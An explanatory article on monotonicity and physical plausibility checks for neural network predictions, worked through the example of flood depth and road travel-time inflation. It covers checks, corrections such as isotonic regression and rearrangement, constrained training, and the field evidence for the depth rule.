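# Monotonicity and physical plausibility checks on neural network predictions

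## Flood depth, travel time and the idea of a consistency check

In many fields where neural networks make numerical predictions, we know from physics or experience which way the prediction should move when an input changes. For example, deeper water on a road should not make the drive through it faster. A network learns from examples rather than from such rules, so it can predict well on average and still break one. Monotonicity and physical plausibility checks test for these failures. Researchers have also developed methods for repairing predictions that break a rule, and for training networks that break it less often or not at all.

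A network might predict travel-time inflation for one stretch of road. Inflation is the travel time when the road is flooded divided by the travel time when it is dry. At four flood depths, the network predicts these values (the numbers are invented).

| Water depth | 0 mm | 100 mm | 200 mm | 300 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted inflation | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.0 |

The value at 200 mm does not fit the others. If deeper water never speeds up traffic on this road, then 2.3 and 1.9 cannot both be right. Finding this inconsistency took only two of the network's outputs and that assumption, with no measured travel times. Field measurements of speed against depth are still needed to determine how far the assumption holds.

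This matters because the true travel time is seldom available when someone needs the prediction. *Assessing transport resilience to heavy rainfall* (2026) simulates a storm that puts at least a centimetre of water on 48,844 road links, 15.3% of the network, within two hours. At the worst point, 2,645 links are under 30 cm or more of water and count as closed, and six hours after the rain begins, 40,145 links are still wet. To measure the true travel times, an operator would have to time a vehicle on each of those links while the water was at the depth in question. Drivers presumably avoid deep water when they can, so the most deeply flooded roads would have the fewest timings. Depth readings can be unreliable too. *Observation-Guided Neural Surrogate Learning for Scientific Simulation Emulation* (2026), which trains a network to imitate a slow flood simulation, lists real-time data and the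 handling of failed sensors among the things its method would still need before operational use.

Researchers often lack measured travel times too. *Nonuniform and inequitable healthcare accessibility losses during flooding-amplified congestion across US cities* (2026) takes its travel times from a traffic simulation that closes every road under more than 0.3 m of water, slows traffic on roads under shallower water by an assumed relationship, and keeps travel demand at its dry-weather level. A neural network's score against such a simulation does not show how closely its predictions match real travel times.

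Even where good reference data exist, the usual score is an average, which can be good even when the most important predictions are bad. *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* (2026) reports an example. One version of its flood network, trained with a uniform penalty on false alarms, found only 17% of the street pixels that were truly flooded, but this failure did not show in the average error. A comparison network with a generic smoothness penalty found only 1%, although its average error was competitive. The smoothing had removed the flooded streets, which appear as thin lines, and each missed pixel could mean traffic sent into water.

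### The rule, stated exactly

Let x stand for everything the network takes as input (the road, the hour, the number of lanes and so on) and let d be the water depth, one of those inputs. Write f for the network's prediction. The monotonicity rule for depth is then

f(x with depth d′) ≥ f(x with depth d) whenever d′ > d and all else is equal.

More generally, a monotonicity rule requires that a prediction never move in the wrong direction when one named input rises and all other inputs stay fixed. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (Alif and Afrin, 2026) gives each rule a sign, +1 if the input may only push the prediction up and −1 if it may only push it down. In the paper's slope version of the rule, the slope of the prediction with respect to the named input, multiplied by the sign, is never negative, except perhaps at isolated kinks, where the slope does not exist. A violation is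 a pair of inputs at which the network breaks the rule, or a single point in the slope version. The four depths above make six pairs, and only one, 100 mm with 200 mm, is a violation.

The rule applies only when all else is equal. A small increase in travel time on a motorway under 200 mm of water and a large one on an alley under 100 mm don't violate it, because the two roads differ. This is easy to overlook when measuring violations on real data, where no two records agree in everything but depth. Alif and Afrin illustrate the problem with the function f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a is positive. For any fixed x₂, the function rises with x₁, so it obeys the rule. But if x₁ and x₂ are independent and pairs of records are drawn at random, the share of pairs in which the record with the larger x₁ gets the smaller prediction approaches one half as b grows relative to a. In this example, the share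 is zero only if the function ignores x₂, so the measure penalizes the use of any other input.

The rule concerns the function and not the data, so a tester can apply it anywhere in the range of possible inputs, including depths that no recorded flood has reached on that road. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for any of these inputs.

A monotonicity rule is one member of a wider family. A physical plausibility constraint is any requirement on predictions that comes from physical knowledge, and three other sorts turn up often:

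- A bound limits a single value. von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, a survey of ways to combine knowledge with training data, use the speed of light as their example. The traffic equivalent is humbler: Afolayan, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *GSPINN*, note that purely data-driven traffic models can predict speeds above the speed limit.
- A conserved total ties several outputs together. *DUALFloodGNN* (2025) describes a flood network that predicts both the volume of water in each area and the flow between areas. Its training rewards agreement between the two: water that flows in and does not flow out must show up as stored volume, in each locality and over the whole map.
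- An ordering fixes which of two outputs is larger. Water deeper in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it, to take another example from von Rueden and colleagues.

Whether a constraint is an ordering or a monotonicity rule depends on how the network is set up. If the network returns a whole column of lake densities at once, the relation between density and depth is an ordering among its outputs. If it takes depth as an input and returns one density per query, the same relation is a monotonicity rule. Software can test a bound on each prediction as it arrives, but testing a monotonicity rule requires a second query. For example, a travel-time inflation of 1.9 for a road under 200 mm of water looks reasonable on its own.

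### Check, correct, constrain

A rule like this can do three different jobs, and people confuse them. Von Rueden and colleagues sort the literature by where knowledge enters: the training data, the design of the network, the learning procedure or the final output. At the output, they write, one can discard predictions that break a known constraint or mark them as suspicious. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) likewise groups comparing, benchmarking and post-processing the output under one heading. But marking a number and replacing it have very different consequences for anyone relying on the predictions.

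A post-hoc check examines a trained network or its outputs, before release or while the system is in use. It reports violations but doesn't correct them. Applied to the four depths, it flags the predictions at 100 mm and 200 mm, which stay at 2.3 and 1.9. A person or other software then has to decide what to do.

A post-hoc correction changes a network's predictions before anyone uses them, but doesn't change the network itself. One simple method carries the highest value so far forward, which gives 1.0, 2.3, 2.3 and 6.0. Another averages the two values that are out of order, which gives 1.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 6.0. Both sequences obey the rule, but neither uses any new information about the road. Unless the software logs the change, the user sees a smooth, sensible curve with no sign that the original predictions broke the rule, and a check run after the correction finds no violation.

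Constrained training acts earliest, while the network is learning or when its designers lay it out, and what it changes is the network itself. Afolayan and colleagues do it with a penalty. Their network predicts trip times from features of the road, and their concern was that a data-driven model may predict shorter trips when the road gets longer. For each feature that ought to lengthen a trip, they take the slope of the predicted time with respect to that feature. A slope of zero or more costs nothing, and a negative slope adds its own size to the penalty. Training then minimises

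prediction error + λ × average penalty,

where λ sets how much the rule counts against accuracy. A penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The stricter route is a network that is monotone by construction, meaning that its architecture obeys the rule whatever values its weights take. Constrained training raises no alarm in use. After a penalty, a check still has something to look for. With a network that is monotone by construction, a check of the same rule will stay quiet for ever, including on the days when the predictions are badly wrong.

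One rule can serve in more than one of these roles. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, noticed that a network detecting cars in street video would miss a car for a frame and then detect it again, although real cars do not vanish and reappear. They wrote a short function to check for this flicker. The same software can correct the error by filling in the missing car from the neighbouring frames. They also retrained the detector on 1,000 extra frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker check, using labels generated by the software instead of new human labels. Its accuracy score rose from 34.4 to 49.9. Retraining is a looser constraint than a penalty, because the rule affects the network only through its training examples.

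### Silent errors, and how good a check is

An alarm is useful because most wrong predictions do not look wrong. A silent error is a wrong prediction delivered without a crash, warning or sign of low confidence. In software engineering, *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) draws a closely related distinction between bugs that crash or freeze a program and silent bugs, which produce incorrect output and raise no error. If 1.9 is the wrong value in the flood example, a route planner gets no sign of the error and may send cars down the deeper road.

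Flagging a network's low-confidence predictions misses the errors it makes with high confidence. Some of the errors that Kang and colleagues' rules caught in street video were at the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence, so an uncertainty monitor would not have flagged them.

Two measures of a check's quality are precision, the share of alarms that point to real errors, and recall, the share of real errors that raise an alarm. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a network makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and a check raises 20 alarms, 19 of them justified. The precision is 95% and the recall 19%. An operator who looked only at the alarms would think very well of this check, even though it missed 81 of the 100 errors.

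Precision is much easier to measure than recall. Kang and colleagues checked by hand 50 randomly chosen alarms for each of their rules and found that between 88% and 100% pointed to a mistake by the network. Measuring recall would have meant counting the mistakes that set off no alarm, and they do not report that count.

The precision of a monotonicity check depends mostly on its rule. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, mainly use rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a genuine fault, and accept that they may find fewer faults as a result. Rules about traffic usually have exceptions. Afolayan and colleagues assume that a longer signal cycle lengthens trips, but concede that this can fail where signals are closely coordinated or the road is already saturated, so a violation flagged in those conditions could be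 a false alarm.

The check's recall is limited because wrong predictions can still satisfy the monotonicity rule. A network that returned an inflation of 1.0 at every depth, including 300 mm, would satisfy it, as would one that doubled every true value.

### Where the idea comes from

Software testers met this problem long before neural networks were in wide use. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, which is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct, but many programs have no practical one. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the sine function. Few people can tell whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12), but because sin(x) = sin(π − x), anyone can run the program again on π − 12 and check that the two results agree.

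The name and the general method come from *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). They were motivated partly by missing oracles. They also thought it wasteful to discard tests that a program had passed, and they worried about errors that survive into daily use, where there is so much output that nobody normally verifies it. They proposed building new tests from the old ones. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points on a map. The answer is hard to confirm on a large map, but if there are no one-way streets, the trip back must be as long as the trip out. The two legs of a shortest path must also add up to the whole. They show a program with one faulty line, which overwrites a stored distance without checking whether the new one is shorter. The program returns a distance of 34 for a trip from c to a. Running it from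 a to c, and on the legs by way of b, exposes the fault.

Segura and colleagues point out that others had used equalities of this sort before 1998. In their account, the new step was to allow any relation between runs, including inequalities. In their search-engine example, adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results, which is in effect a monotonicity rule. Google passed this check, returning about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing".

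A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks the direction or size of the change in output. In the general form that Fluri and colleagues give for machine learning models, if the inputs stand in relation P, the correct outputs must stand in relation Q. For the flooded road, P is "same road, same conditions, deeper water" and Q is "at least as slow".

The method is also useful where an oracle exists but is too slow to use routinely. Zacher and Lienkamp (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility*, trained neural networks to estimate how much a proposed bus network would improve people's access to shops, jobs and services. In their benchmark, the full routing calculation took about two minutes per proposal, while the neural network took about a twentieth of a second. One of their tests deletes the bus route but leaves the stop, after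 which the predicted benefit should almost disappear. They ran the slow calculation on a limited set of constructed cases to confirm several of the expected responses before counting a departure from them as the neural network's failure. They either derived the remaining relations by reasoning (for example, a stop without a route adds no service) or treated them as stress tests with no exact counterpart in a real bus network.

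## When travel time does and does not rise with flood depth

The field evidence for the depth rule is thinner than the rule's plausibility suggests. As far as its makers knew, the first curve relating driving speed to flood depth was the one in Pregnolato, Ford and colleagues (2017), *The impact of flooding on road transport*. Earlier models had usually treated a flooded road as either fully open or fully closed. The curve is

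v = 0.0009w² − 0.5529w + 86.9448,

where w is the water depth in millimetres and v the speed in kilometres per hour. It has an R-squared of 0.95, meaning that it accounts for 95% of the variation in speed among the ten points behind it. At 300 mm, roughly where an ordinary car starts to float, the road counts as impassable.

Only two of the ten points come from videos that the team analysed. One shows a car in Bromsgrove driving through 87 mm of water at 40 km/h, and the other shows a car in Perth driving through 125 mm at 26 km/h. The team estimated depth from how much of the wheel was under water, and speed from how long the car took to pass road markings or other objects of known size. Two more points come from an earlier study of flooding in Newcastle. The other six are an unflooded speed, a formula for aquaplaning, a test condition for electric vehicles, two pieces of motoring advice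 and the floating depth. Speed falls with each deeper point, as the rule requires. But the points are weak evidence of what drivers do, because v is the highest speed at which a driver keeps safe control, not the average speed of traffic, and some of the points are recommendations to go slowly in deep water.

Dividing the curve's speed at zero depth by its speed at a given depth gives the travel-time inflation at that depth. The last row of the table shows the inflation for an alternative curve, v = v₀·e^(−9h), where h is the depth in metres and v₀ is the speed without water. *Functionality assessment of road network combining flood roadworthiness and graph topology* (He, Pregnolato and colleagues, 2024) takes this alternative curve from earlier work.

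| Water depth | 0 mm | 100 mm | 200 mm | 300 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, quadratic curve (km/h) | 86.9 | 40.7 | 12.4 | 2.1 |
| Inflation, quadratic curve | 1.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 42 |
| Inflation, exponential curve | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 15 |

The two curves roughly agree up to 200 mm, then diverge. The inflation factor of 42 is not very reliable, because the data point at 300 mm was a speed of zero and the fitted curve is off by 2 km/h there. Inflation also depends on the baseline speed. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the quadratic would predict no slowdown until the water reached about 76 mm. Inflation would stay at 1.0 up to that depth, so the rule has to be "at least as slow" rather than "slower".

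The quadratic also breaks the monotonicity rule if someone extends it past its data. Its slope, 0.0018w − 0.5529, reaches zero at about 307 mm, and beyond that depth the predicted speed rises again, to 10 km/h at 400 mm and 79 km/h at 600 mm. *Indirect Costs of Floods*, a study of Chilean highways by Contreras-Jara, Echaveguren and colleagues, avoids this for light vehicles by setting the speed to zero above 300 mm. It treats roads as passable for heavy vehicles up to 1,000 mm, where the formula would give 434 km/h, but its table of operating conditions lists 10 km/h. Anyone who generates training data from the formula needs a similar cut-off, or the network will learn the violation from its examples.

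### Drivers timed in floodwater

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A Systematic Methodology to Study Driving Adaptation Effects under Flooding Conditions*, Pérez Lázaro (2020) tracked 51 vehicles through floods on two Scottish roads. The data came from two videos, one of which Pregnolato and colleagues had also used. Pérez Lázaro objects that they took a single car from each of their videos, and that the car in Perth was stuck behind another vehicle. The thesis therefore separates drivers with a clear road from those following another vehicle.

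| Water depth | 45 mm | 65 mm | 125 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, clear road (km/h) | 31.6 | 26.4 | 16.9 |
| Average speed, following (km/h) | 27.3 | 24.4 | 14.1 |
| Average headway, following (s) | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.5 |

Speed falls and headway grows with depth, as expected. However, the quadratic curve gives 64, 55 and 32 km/h at these three depths, about twice the observed speeds of drivers with a clear road. The speed limit of about 50 km/h explains part of the gap, but not at 125 mm. A check on only the direction of change is therefore better supported than one on its size.

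Even the direction rests on few observations. The depths are uncertain by 15 mm either way and the speeds by about 3 km/h, so the error ranges for 45 mm and 65 mm overlap. The 125 mm measurements come from a different road, so more than depth changed. On that road, some drivers who met no oncoming traffic took the shallower middle and crossed faster, so the depth under a car depended partly on the driver's choice of path. The thesis also fits a curve to the speeds, but it accepts only curves that fall throughout, and rejects a polynomial because it reaches a minimum near 250 mm. This is sensible for building a simulation, but it means the fitted curve isn't separate evidence for the rule.

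### One stretch of road

There is a strong physical case that travel time on a single segment rises with flood depth, provided that the comparison holds factors such as the vehicle and the speed of the water fixed. Pregnolato and colleagues cite evidence that 150 mm of water can stall a small car, while some off-road vehicles can manage 450 mm or more. A current can also push a car sideways at a depth that would be safe in still water.

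Travel time also depends on the length of the flooded stretch, so a long shallow flood can easily add more time than a short deep one. The water on the more deeply flooded Scottish road covered about 30 metres. Crossing it at 16.9 km/h instead of 50 km/h adds roughly four seconds, which multiplies the travel time by 3 over the flooded patch but by only 1.06 over a kilometre of road containing it.

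Traffic is the hardest thing to keep fixed. Mamuyac, Delos Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Traffic Behavior on Flooded Roads of Metro Manila*, counted vehicles at 15 sites in half-hour traffic-camera recordings, with and without flooding. Traffic fell by 58% at the Dario Bridge site, where the water reached 40 cm, and by 53% at a site with 33 cm. At two sites with shallow water, it fell by 6% and 10%. They did not measure speeds, but fewer vehicles normally means less congestion.

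How far can thinner traffic offset the water? Contreras-Jara and colleagues use a standard congestion formula, which for their larger roads is

t = t₀ × [1 + 1.5 × (f/c)⁵],

where t₀ is the travel time on the empty road, f the traffic and c the road's capacity. Take an invented road with t₀ = 60 seconds that is exactly full in a dry rush hour. The formula gives 150 seconds. Now let water halve the safe speed, so that t₀ becomes 120 seconds. With the same traffic, the trip takes 300 seconds. If 58% of the traffic stays away, it takes 122 seconds, and the flooded road is faster than the dry one.

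That result assumes, as Contreras-Jara and colleagues do, that water does not change the road's capacity. The long headways in Scotland suggest that water reduces it. Pérez Lázaro's rough estimates put capacity at about 1,290 vehicles an hour under 65 mm of water and 660 under 125 mm. If capacity on the invented road also halves, the trip takes 195 seconds and the flooded road is again the slower one. Lane closures also reduce capacity. In Manila, drivers of small cars squeezed into the remaining usable lanes and blocked larger vehicles that could have driven through the water.

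A tester who raises the flood depth has to hold the traffic volume and the number of open lanes constant, which is possible only if both are inputs to the network. A network given depth but not traffic predicts the average travel time over the traffic that usually accompanies that depth. The true average may fall as the water rises, so a perfectly accurate prediction could fail the monotonicity check.

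### Routes and networks

If deeper water never shortens the travel time on any segment, and one driver's choices do not affect anyone else, then deeper water cannot shorten the total time for a fixed route. It also cannot shorten the time for the fastest available route, because every candidate route is at least as slow as before.

Real drivers affect each other's travel times. *Flood-induced traffic congestion and accessibility loss for urban road networks* (He, Carhart and colleagues, 2026) simulated central Bristol with a fixed number of trips and drivers who were fully informed about the flooding. Traffic moved from flooded minor roads to the main routes in the centre, where congestion increased. Such a shift can reduce travel time for drivers who stay on a flooded road and increase it on a dry road, and the depth on the road itself explains neither change.

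Rerouting can even make everyone's trip shorter. Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, is the finding that closing a road can speed up all traffic when each driver picks the fastest route for themselves. A small invented network shows how this can happen in a flood. Each morning 4,000 drivers go from S to E, either through A or through B:

- S to A and B to E are narrow roads, each taking (number of drivers ÷ 100) minutes.
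- A to E and S to B are wide roads, each taking 45 minutes whatever the traffic.
- A one-way shortcut from A to B takes 3 minutes when dry.

On a dry day everyone drives S–A–B–E, which takes 40 + 3 + 40 = 83 minutes. Turning off onto a wide road would make the trip 85 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. If only the shortcut from A to B floods, its 3-minute travel time is multiplied by the inflation factor from the quadratic curve. Drivers then switch routes until no one can save time by changing.

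| Depth on the shortcut | Time on the shortcut | Drivers using it | Whole trip, every driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 3 min | 4,000 | 83 min |
| 100 mm | 6.4 min | about 3,720 | 84 min |
| 200 mm | 21 min | about 780 | 69 min |
| 300 mm (closed) | – | 0 | 65 min |

The rule holds for the shortcut at every depth, but not for the whole trip, because the shortcut had been drawing every driver onto both narrow roads and flooding it spreads them out again. A network that predicts trip times from S to E should therefore predict a fall between 100 mm and 200 mm.

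The example proves that the rule can fail for trips, but not that it often does. In simulations, floods usually increase travel times in cities. In Pregnolato's doctoral thesis, *Risk analysis of the disruption to urban transport networks from pluvial flooding* (2017), a simulated 1-in-200-year rainstorm raises travel times in Newcastle by more than 50%.

Cancelled trips are a more ordinary reason for a network-wide measure of travel time to fall as flooding deepens. Automotive Fleet's *Harvey Nearly Halts Commercial Fleet Activity in Houston* (2017) reports that commercial vehicle activity in the Houston area fell by 88% during Hurricane Harvey among fleets using one tracking service. If trips fell by that much, the remaining ones would have to take more than eight times as long for total driving time to rise. Mamuyac and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier model of Manila,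 in which flooding did not necessarily increase total hours travelled because smaller vehicles might avoid the flooded routes.

Drivers also change when they travel. About 50 mm of rain fell on Newcastle in two hours on the afternoon of 28 June 2012. Pregnolato and colleagues found that traffic was almost 300 vehicles an hour above normal as the storm began, probably because people who had seen the forecast left early. An hour later, when the evening rush should have been starting, traffic fell sharply below normal, then recovered as the water drained. The counters did not record speed or depth, and a blocked road further back might also have reduced the count, so we cannot attribute even the drop in traffic to water at the counter.

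### Only the vehicles that get through

Travel-time records are also biased because vehicles that turn back have no crossing time to record. In Manila, the number of sedans and motorcycles on flooded roads fell more than the number of other light vehicles, while vans and SUVs declined least and increased on some roads. The mix of vehicles included in the average travel time therefore changes with depth.

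In an invented example, eight cars and two lorries cross a road under 150 mm of water. The cars take 90 seconds each and the lorries 40, so the average is 80 seconds. At 350 mm the cars turn back and the lorries take 60 seconds each. The recorded average falls to 60 seconds, even though the deeper water slowed the lorries and stopped the cars. A network trained on such averages could learn that deep water speeds up traffic, much as a network can learn the wrong response to insulin from misleading correlations in blood glucose records. Recording the vehicle type and comparing like with like removes this error, but the data still contain no crossing times for cars at 350 mm.

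Better records would help, but they are hard to collect during floods. Contreras-Jara and colleagues calibrated their traffic model only for normal conditions because they had no reliable traffic data from after floods. None of the field studies above measured depth, speed, traffic volume and vehicle type together on one road as the water rose, so the rule for a single segment still rests mainly on vehicle physics and the timings of a few dozen cars.

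### Roads that nobody can use

An impassable road has no travel time, so its travel-time inflation is undefined. The usual limit of 300 mm is only an approximate threshold for when a road becomes impassable. Contreras-Jara and colleagues chose it for light vehicles because their model gives about a 15% chance that traffic is interrupted at that depth. The same formula gives 88% at 500 mm. At the Dario Bridge site in Manila, traffic was still 42% of normal with 400 mm of water at the deepest point, because vehicles could use the shallower lanes.

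One option is to treat a closed road's travel time as infinite. The rule still holds, because infinity is at least as large as any other value, but a network can't train on infinite targets. Replacing infinity with a large number works only if that number is at least as high as every inflation on a passable road. On the quadratic curve, 290 mm already gives an inflation of 38, so if the software writes 20 for every closed road, travel time will appear to fall when the road closes. Writing zero or keeping the dry travel time makes this apparent drop even larger.

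A cleaner arrangement has the network predict separately whether a given type of vehicle can pass and, if it can, how long it takes. Passability has its own monotonicity rule, which is that a road flooded too deeply for a car must not become passable for the same car when the water rises further. The check on travel time then compares only depths at which the road is passable. Route planning can drop the closed road, as He and colleagues did in their 2024 study. The travel time is then that of the detour, which depends on the traffic and water on other roads, so a rule about depth on the closed road no longer applies.

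## What a violation proves and what correcting it achieves

Suppose the depth rule holds on a particular road, with the vehicle and traffic fixed. If a network's prediction falls as the water rises, it must be wrong for at least one depth, and the size of the fall sets a minimum on the error.

Call the prediction at the shallower depth p and the one at the deeper depth q, and let p exceed q by g. The true values, t at the shallower depth and u at the deeper, are unknown, but by the rule u is at least as large as t. Then

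(p − t) + (u − q) = (p − q) + (u − t) ≥ g.

The shallow prediction is too high by p − t, and the deep one is too low by u − q. These errors add up to at least g, so at least one of them is g/2 or more. If the predictions are 2.3 at 100 mm and 1.9 at 200 mm, g is 0.4, so either 2.3 is too high or 1.9 is too low by at least 0.2. On a road that takes 60 seconds when dry, that is an error of at least 12 seconds. The two predictions alone don't guarantee a larger error, because the true inflation might be 2.1 at both depths, and then each prediction would be wrong by exactly 0.2.

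The real error can be much larger than the violation. If the quadratic speed curve held for this road, the true values would be about 2.1 and 7.0, so the prediction of 2.3 would be 0.2 too high and the prediction of 1.9 would be 5.1 too low. These errors add up to 5.3, which is the predicted fall of 0.4 plus the true rise of 4.9.

### Counting the wrong predictions

A tester usually has more than two predictions. In a sweep, the network predicts for the same road at increasing depths. The predictions that are exactly right cannot fall as depth increases, so they form a non-decreasing subsequence (some of the values, kept in their original order). If the sweep has n predictions and its longest non-decreasing subsequence has length L, at most L predictions are exactly right and at least n − L are wrong. *Streaming and Query Once Space Complexity of Longest Increasing Subsequence* (2023) calls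 n − L the distance to monotonicity. In the four-value example, L is 3 because the subsequence can include either 2.3 or 1.9 but not both, so at least one prediction is wrong.

The number of violations can be a poor guide to the number of errors. In the invented sweep 1.0, 5.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0, there are four violations because 5.0 is higher than all four values after it. But the other five values are in order, so the violations prove only that at least one prediction is wrong. The error seems most likely to be 5.0, but the road might really slow traffic fivefold at that depth, in which case 5.0 is correct and all four deeper predictions are wrong. Neither the g/2 bound nor the subsequence bound identifies which predictions are wrong.

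"Wrong" here means not exactly right, which describes almost every numerical prediction, so the count is more useful with a tolerance. If errors of up to τ are acceptable, an acceptable prediction can be at most 2τ below an earlier acceptable one. The tester then looks for the largest set of predictions in which no value is more than 2τ below an earlier one. At least as many predictions have unacceptable errors as are left out of that set. When predictions fall from 2.3 to 1.9, at least one is unacceptable with a tolerance of 0.1, but both might be acceptable with a tolerance of 0.2.

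### Errors that cause no violation

Many errors also go unnoticed because, by the equation above, a prediction falls only if the errors outweigh the true rise between the two depths. On the quadratic curve, inflation rises by 4.9 between 100 mm and 200 mm, so the network could predict 2.3 and then 2.4 without breaking the rule, even though 2.4 is 4.6 too low. The check is most sensitive where true inflation is nearly flat, as in very shallow water on a slow street, and least sensitive where inflation climbs steeply, which on a flooded road means deep water.

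Some errors pass at every depth. The table takes the curve's values as the truth and shows four predictors that never break the rule.

| Water depth | 0 mm | 100 mm | 200 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True inflation | 1.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Constant offset of 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Double the true value | 2.0 | 4.2 | 14.0 |
| Half the true delay | 1.0 | 1.55 | 4.0 |
| Flat, ignoring depth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

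More generally, a monotonicity check depends only on order, so it can't detect an error that amounts to applying an increasing function to the true values. Inflation at zero depth is 1.0 by definition, so testing that value as well exposes the offset and the doubling, but not the halved delay or the flat predictor. Requiring a strict rise with depth would catch the flat predictor, but it would also raise false alarms on slow streets.

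An analyst can use measured travel times to correct some of these errors. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) describes isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps the network's predictions to measured outcomes. This can fix a wrong offset or scale, because the method assumes only that the network has ranked the cases correctly. It can't recover the effect of depth from a flat predictor, because the predictor's outputs don't rank the cases.

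### Three ways to remove a violation

Without measurements, a correction can use only the predictions and the rule. Three common methods give different answers for the same four values.

| Water depth | 0 mm | 100 mm | 200 mm | 300 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Running maximum | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Rearrangement | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6.0 |

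The running maximum carries the highest value so far forward, so it never lowers a prediction.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original. The usual procedure, pooling adjacent violators, works from left to right. In the sequence 1.0, 2.3, 1.9, 6.0, the third value is lower than the second, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 2.1. This average is still above 1.0, so the procedure moves on to 6.0 and stops. If the average had been below 1.0, the procedure would have added 1.0 to the pool. For the sequence 5, 1, 1, the procedure averages 5 and 1 to get 3. The last 1 is below 3, so it joins the pool, and all three positions get the average of the whole sequence, about 2.33.

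Rearrangement sorts the predictions and assigns the smallest to the shallowest depth, the next smallest to the next depth, and so on. It keeps all the original numbers, whereas isotonic regression keeps only their average.

### When the corrected curve is closer to the truth

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2008), in *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, proved that sorting is safe if the rule is true. Let f₀ be the true curve, f the predictions and f* the sorted predictions. If f₀ never falls, then for every power k of 1 or more,

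average of |f* − f₀|ᵏ ≤ average of |f − f₀|ᵏ.

With k = 1 this covers the average error, and with k = 2 the average squared error. The largest error doesn't grow either. All of this holds regardless of how the network produced the predictions or how much data it learned from.

The squared case is easy to verify for two neighbouring predictions. Swapping p and q, when p is too large by g to come first, lowers the sum of their squared errors by

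2 × g × (u − t).

This reduction in squared error is never negative, because the true value u is at least t. Sorting a longer list amounts to a series of such swaps, so it never increases the total squared error. If the true curve is flat, u − t is zero and sorting doesn't change the error. On the quadratic curve, swapping 2.3 and 1.9 lowers the squared error from 26.05 to 22.13, but the prediction at 200 mm is still 4.7 too low.

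A matching result holds for isotonic regression. When two neighbouring values are out of order, replacing both with their average gives a list halfway between the original and the one with those values swapped. The swapped list is no farther from the truth than the original, so the halfway list isn't either. *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression* (Yang and Barber, 2017) proves more generally that applying isotonic regression to any two lists never moves them farther apart by any of the measures above. Isotonic regression leaves a true curve that obeys the rule unchanged, so the corrected predictions are no farther from it than the originals.

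For a single pair, sorting gives a smaller squared error than averaging if the truth rises by more than g/2 between the two depths, and a larger one if it rises by less. For 2.3 and 1.9, the threshold is a rise of 0.2. Without measurements, nobody knows the true rise exactly. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest choosing a method based on how steep one believes the true curve is, or using a mixture of the two, which has the same guarantee.

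The running maximum has no such guarantee for the average error. Suppose a network predicts 5, 1, 1 and the truth is 1, 1, 1.

| Method | Corrected values | Total error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Running maximum | 5, 5, 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Rearrangement | 1, 1, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Midpoint of running maximum and minimum | 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 2 |

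The running maximum copies one bad prediction to every deeper level and triples the total error, but it can't increase the largest error. If every prediction is within e of a non-decreasing truth, no earlier prediction can be more than e above the truth at the current depth, so the running maximum can't be either. Someone who cares only about the worst case could use it safely, and it errs towards longer trips, which is the cautious direction. But one falsely high prediction in shallow water would make every deeper prediction at least as high.

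The last row of the table averages the running maximum with a running minimum taken from the deep end. *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* (2025) includes this average among its corrections for estimated probability distributions. No non-decreasing curve has a smaller maximum difference from the original predictions. *Box-constrained monotone $L_\infty$-approximations to Lipschitz regularizations, with applications to robust testing* (del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán, 2019) proves this for non-increasing curves, and reversing the signs gives the result for depth. The largest change is exactly half the largest fall, which is the g/2 bound again. Staying close to the predictions doesn't guarantee staying close to the truth. In the example, the average has a total error of 6, compared with 4 for the original predictions.

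*Shape-Enforcing Operators for Generic Point and Interval Estimators of Functions* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) sets out general requirements for such corrections. A correction must produce a curve that obeys the rule and leave unchanged any curve that already does. If one curve lies below another, it must still do so after both are corrected. To guarantee an improvement in accuracy, the correction must also never increase the distance between two curves. Clipping predictions to a known range meets all these requirements, so the same reasoning allows software to raise any predicted inflation below 1.0 to 1.0.

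### How much accuracy improves

A guarantee of "no farther from the truth" allows for no improvement at all, and the measured gains vary widely. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated data on children's height and age and fitted curves by several methods. Sorting cut the typical (root-mean-square) error by 2% for the kernel method, which averages nearby observations, and by 65% for a fit built from sine and cosine waves. But the wave fit was so bad that its error after sorting was still nearly three times the kernel method's uncorrected error. A large gain from correction may therefore mean that the predictor needs replacing.

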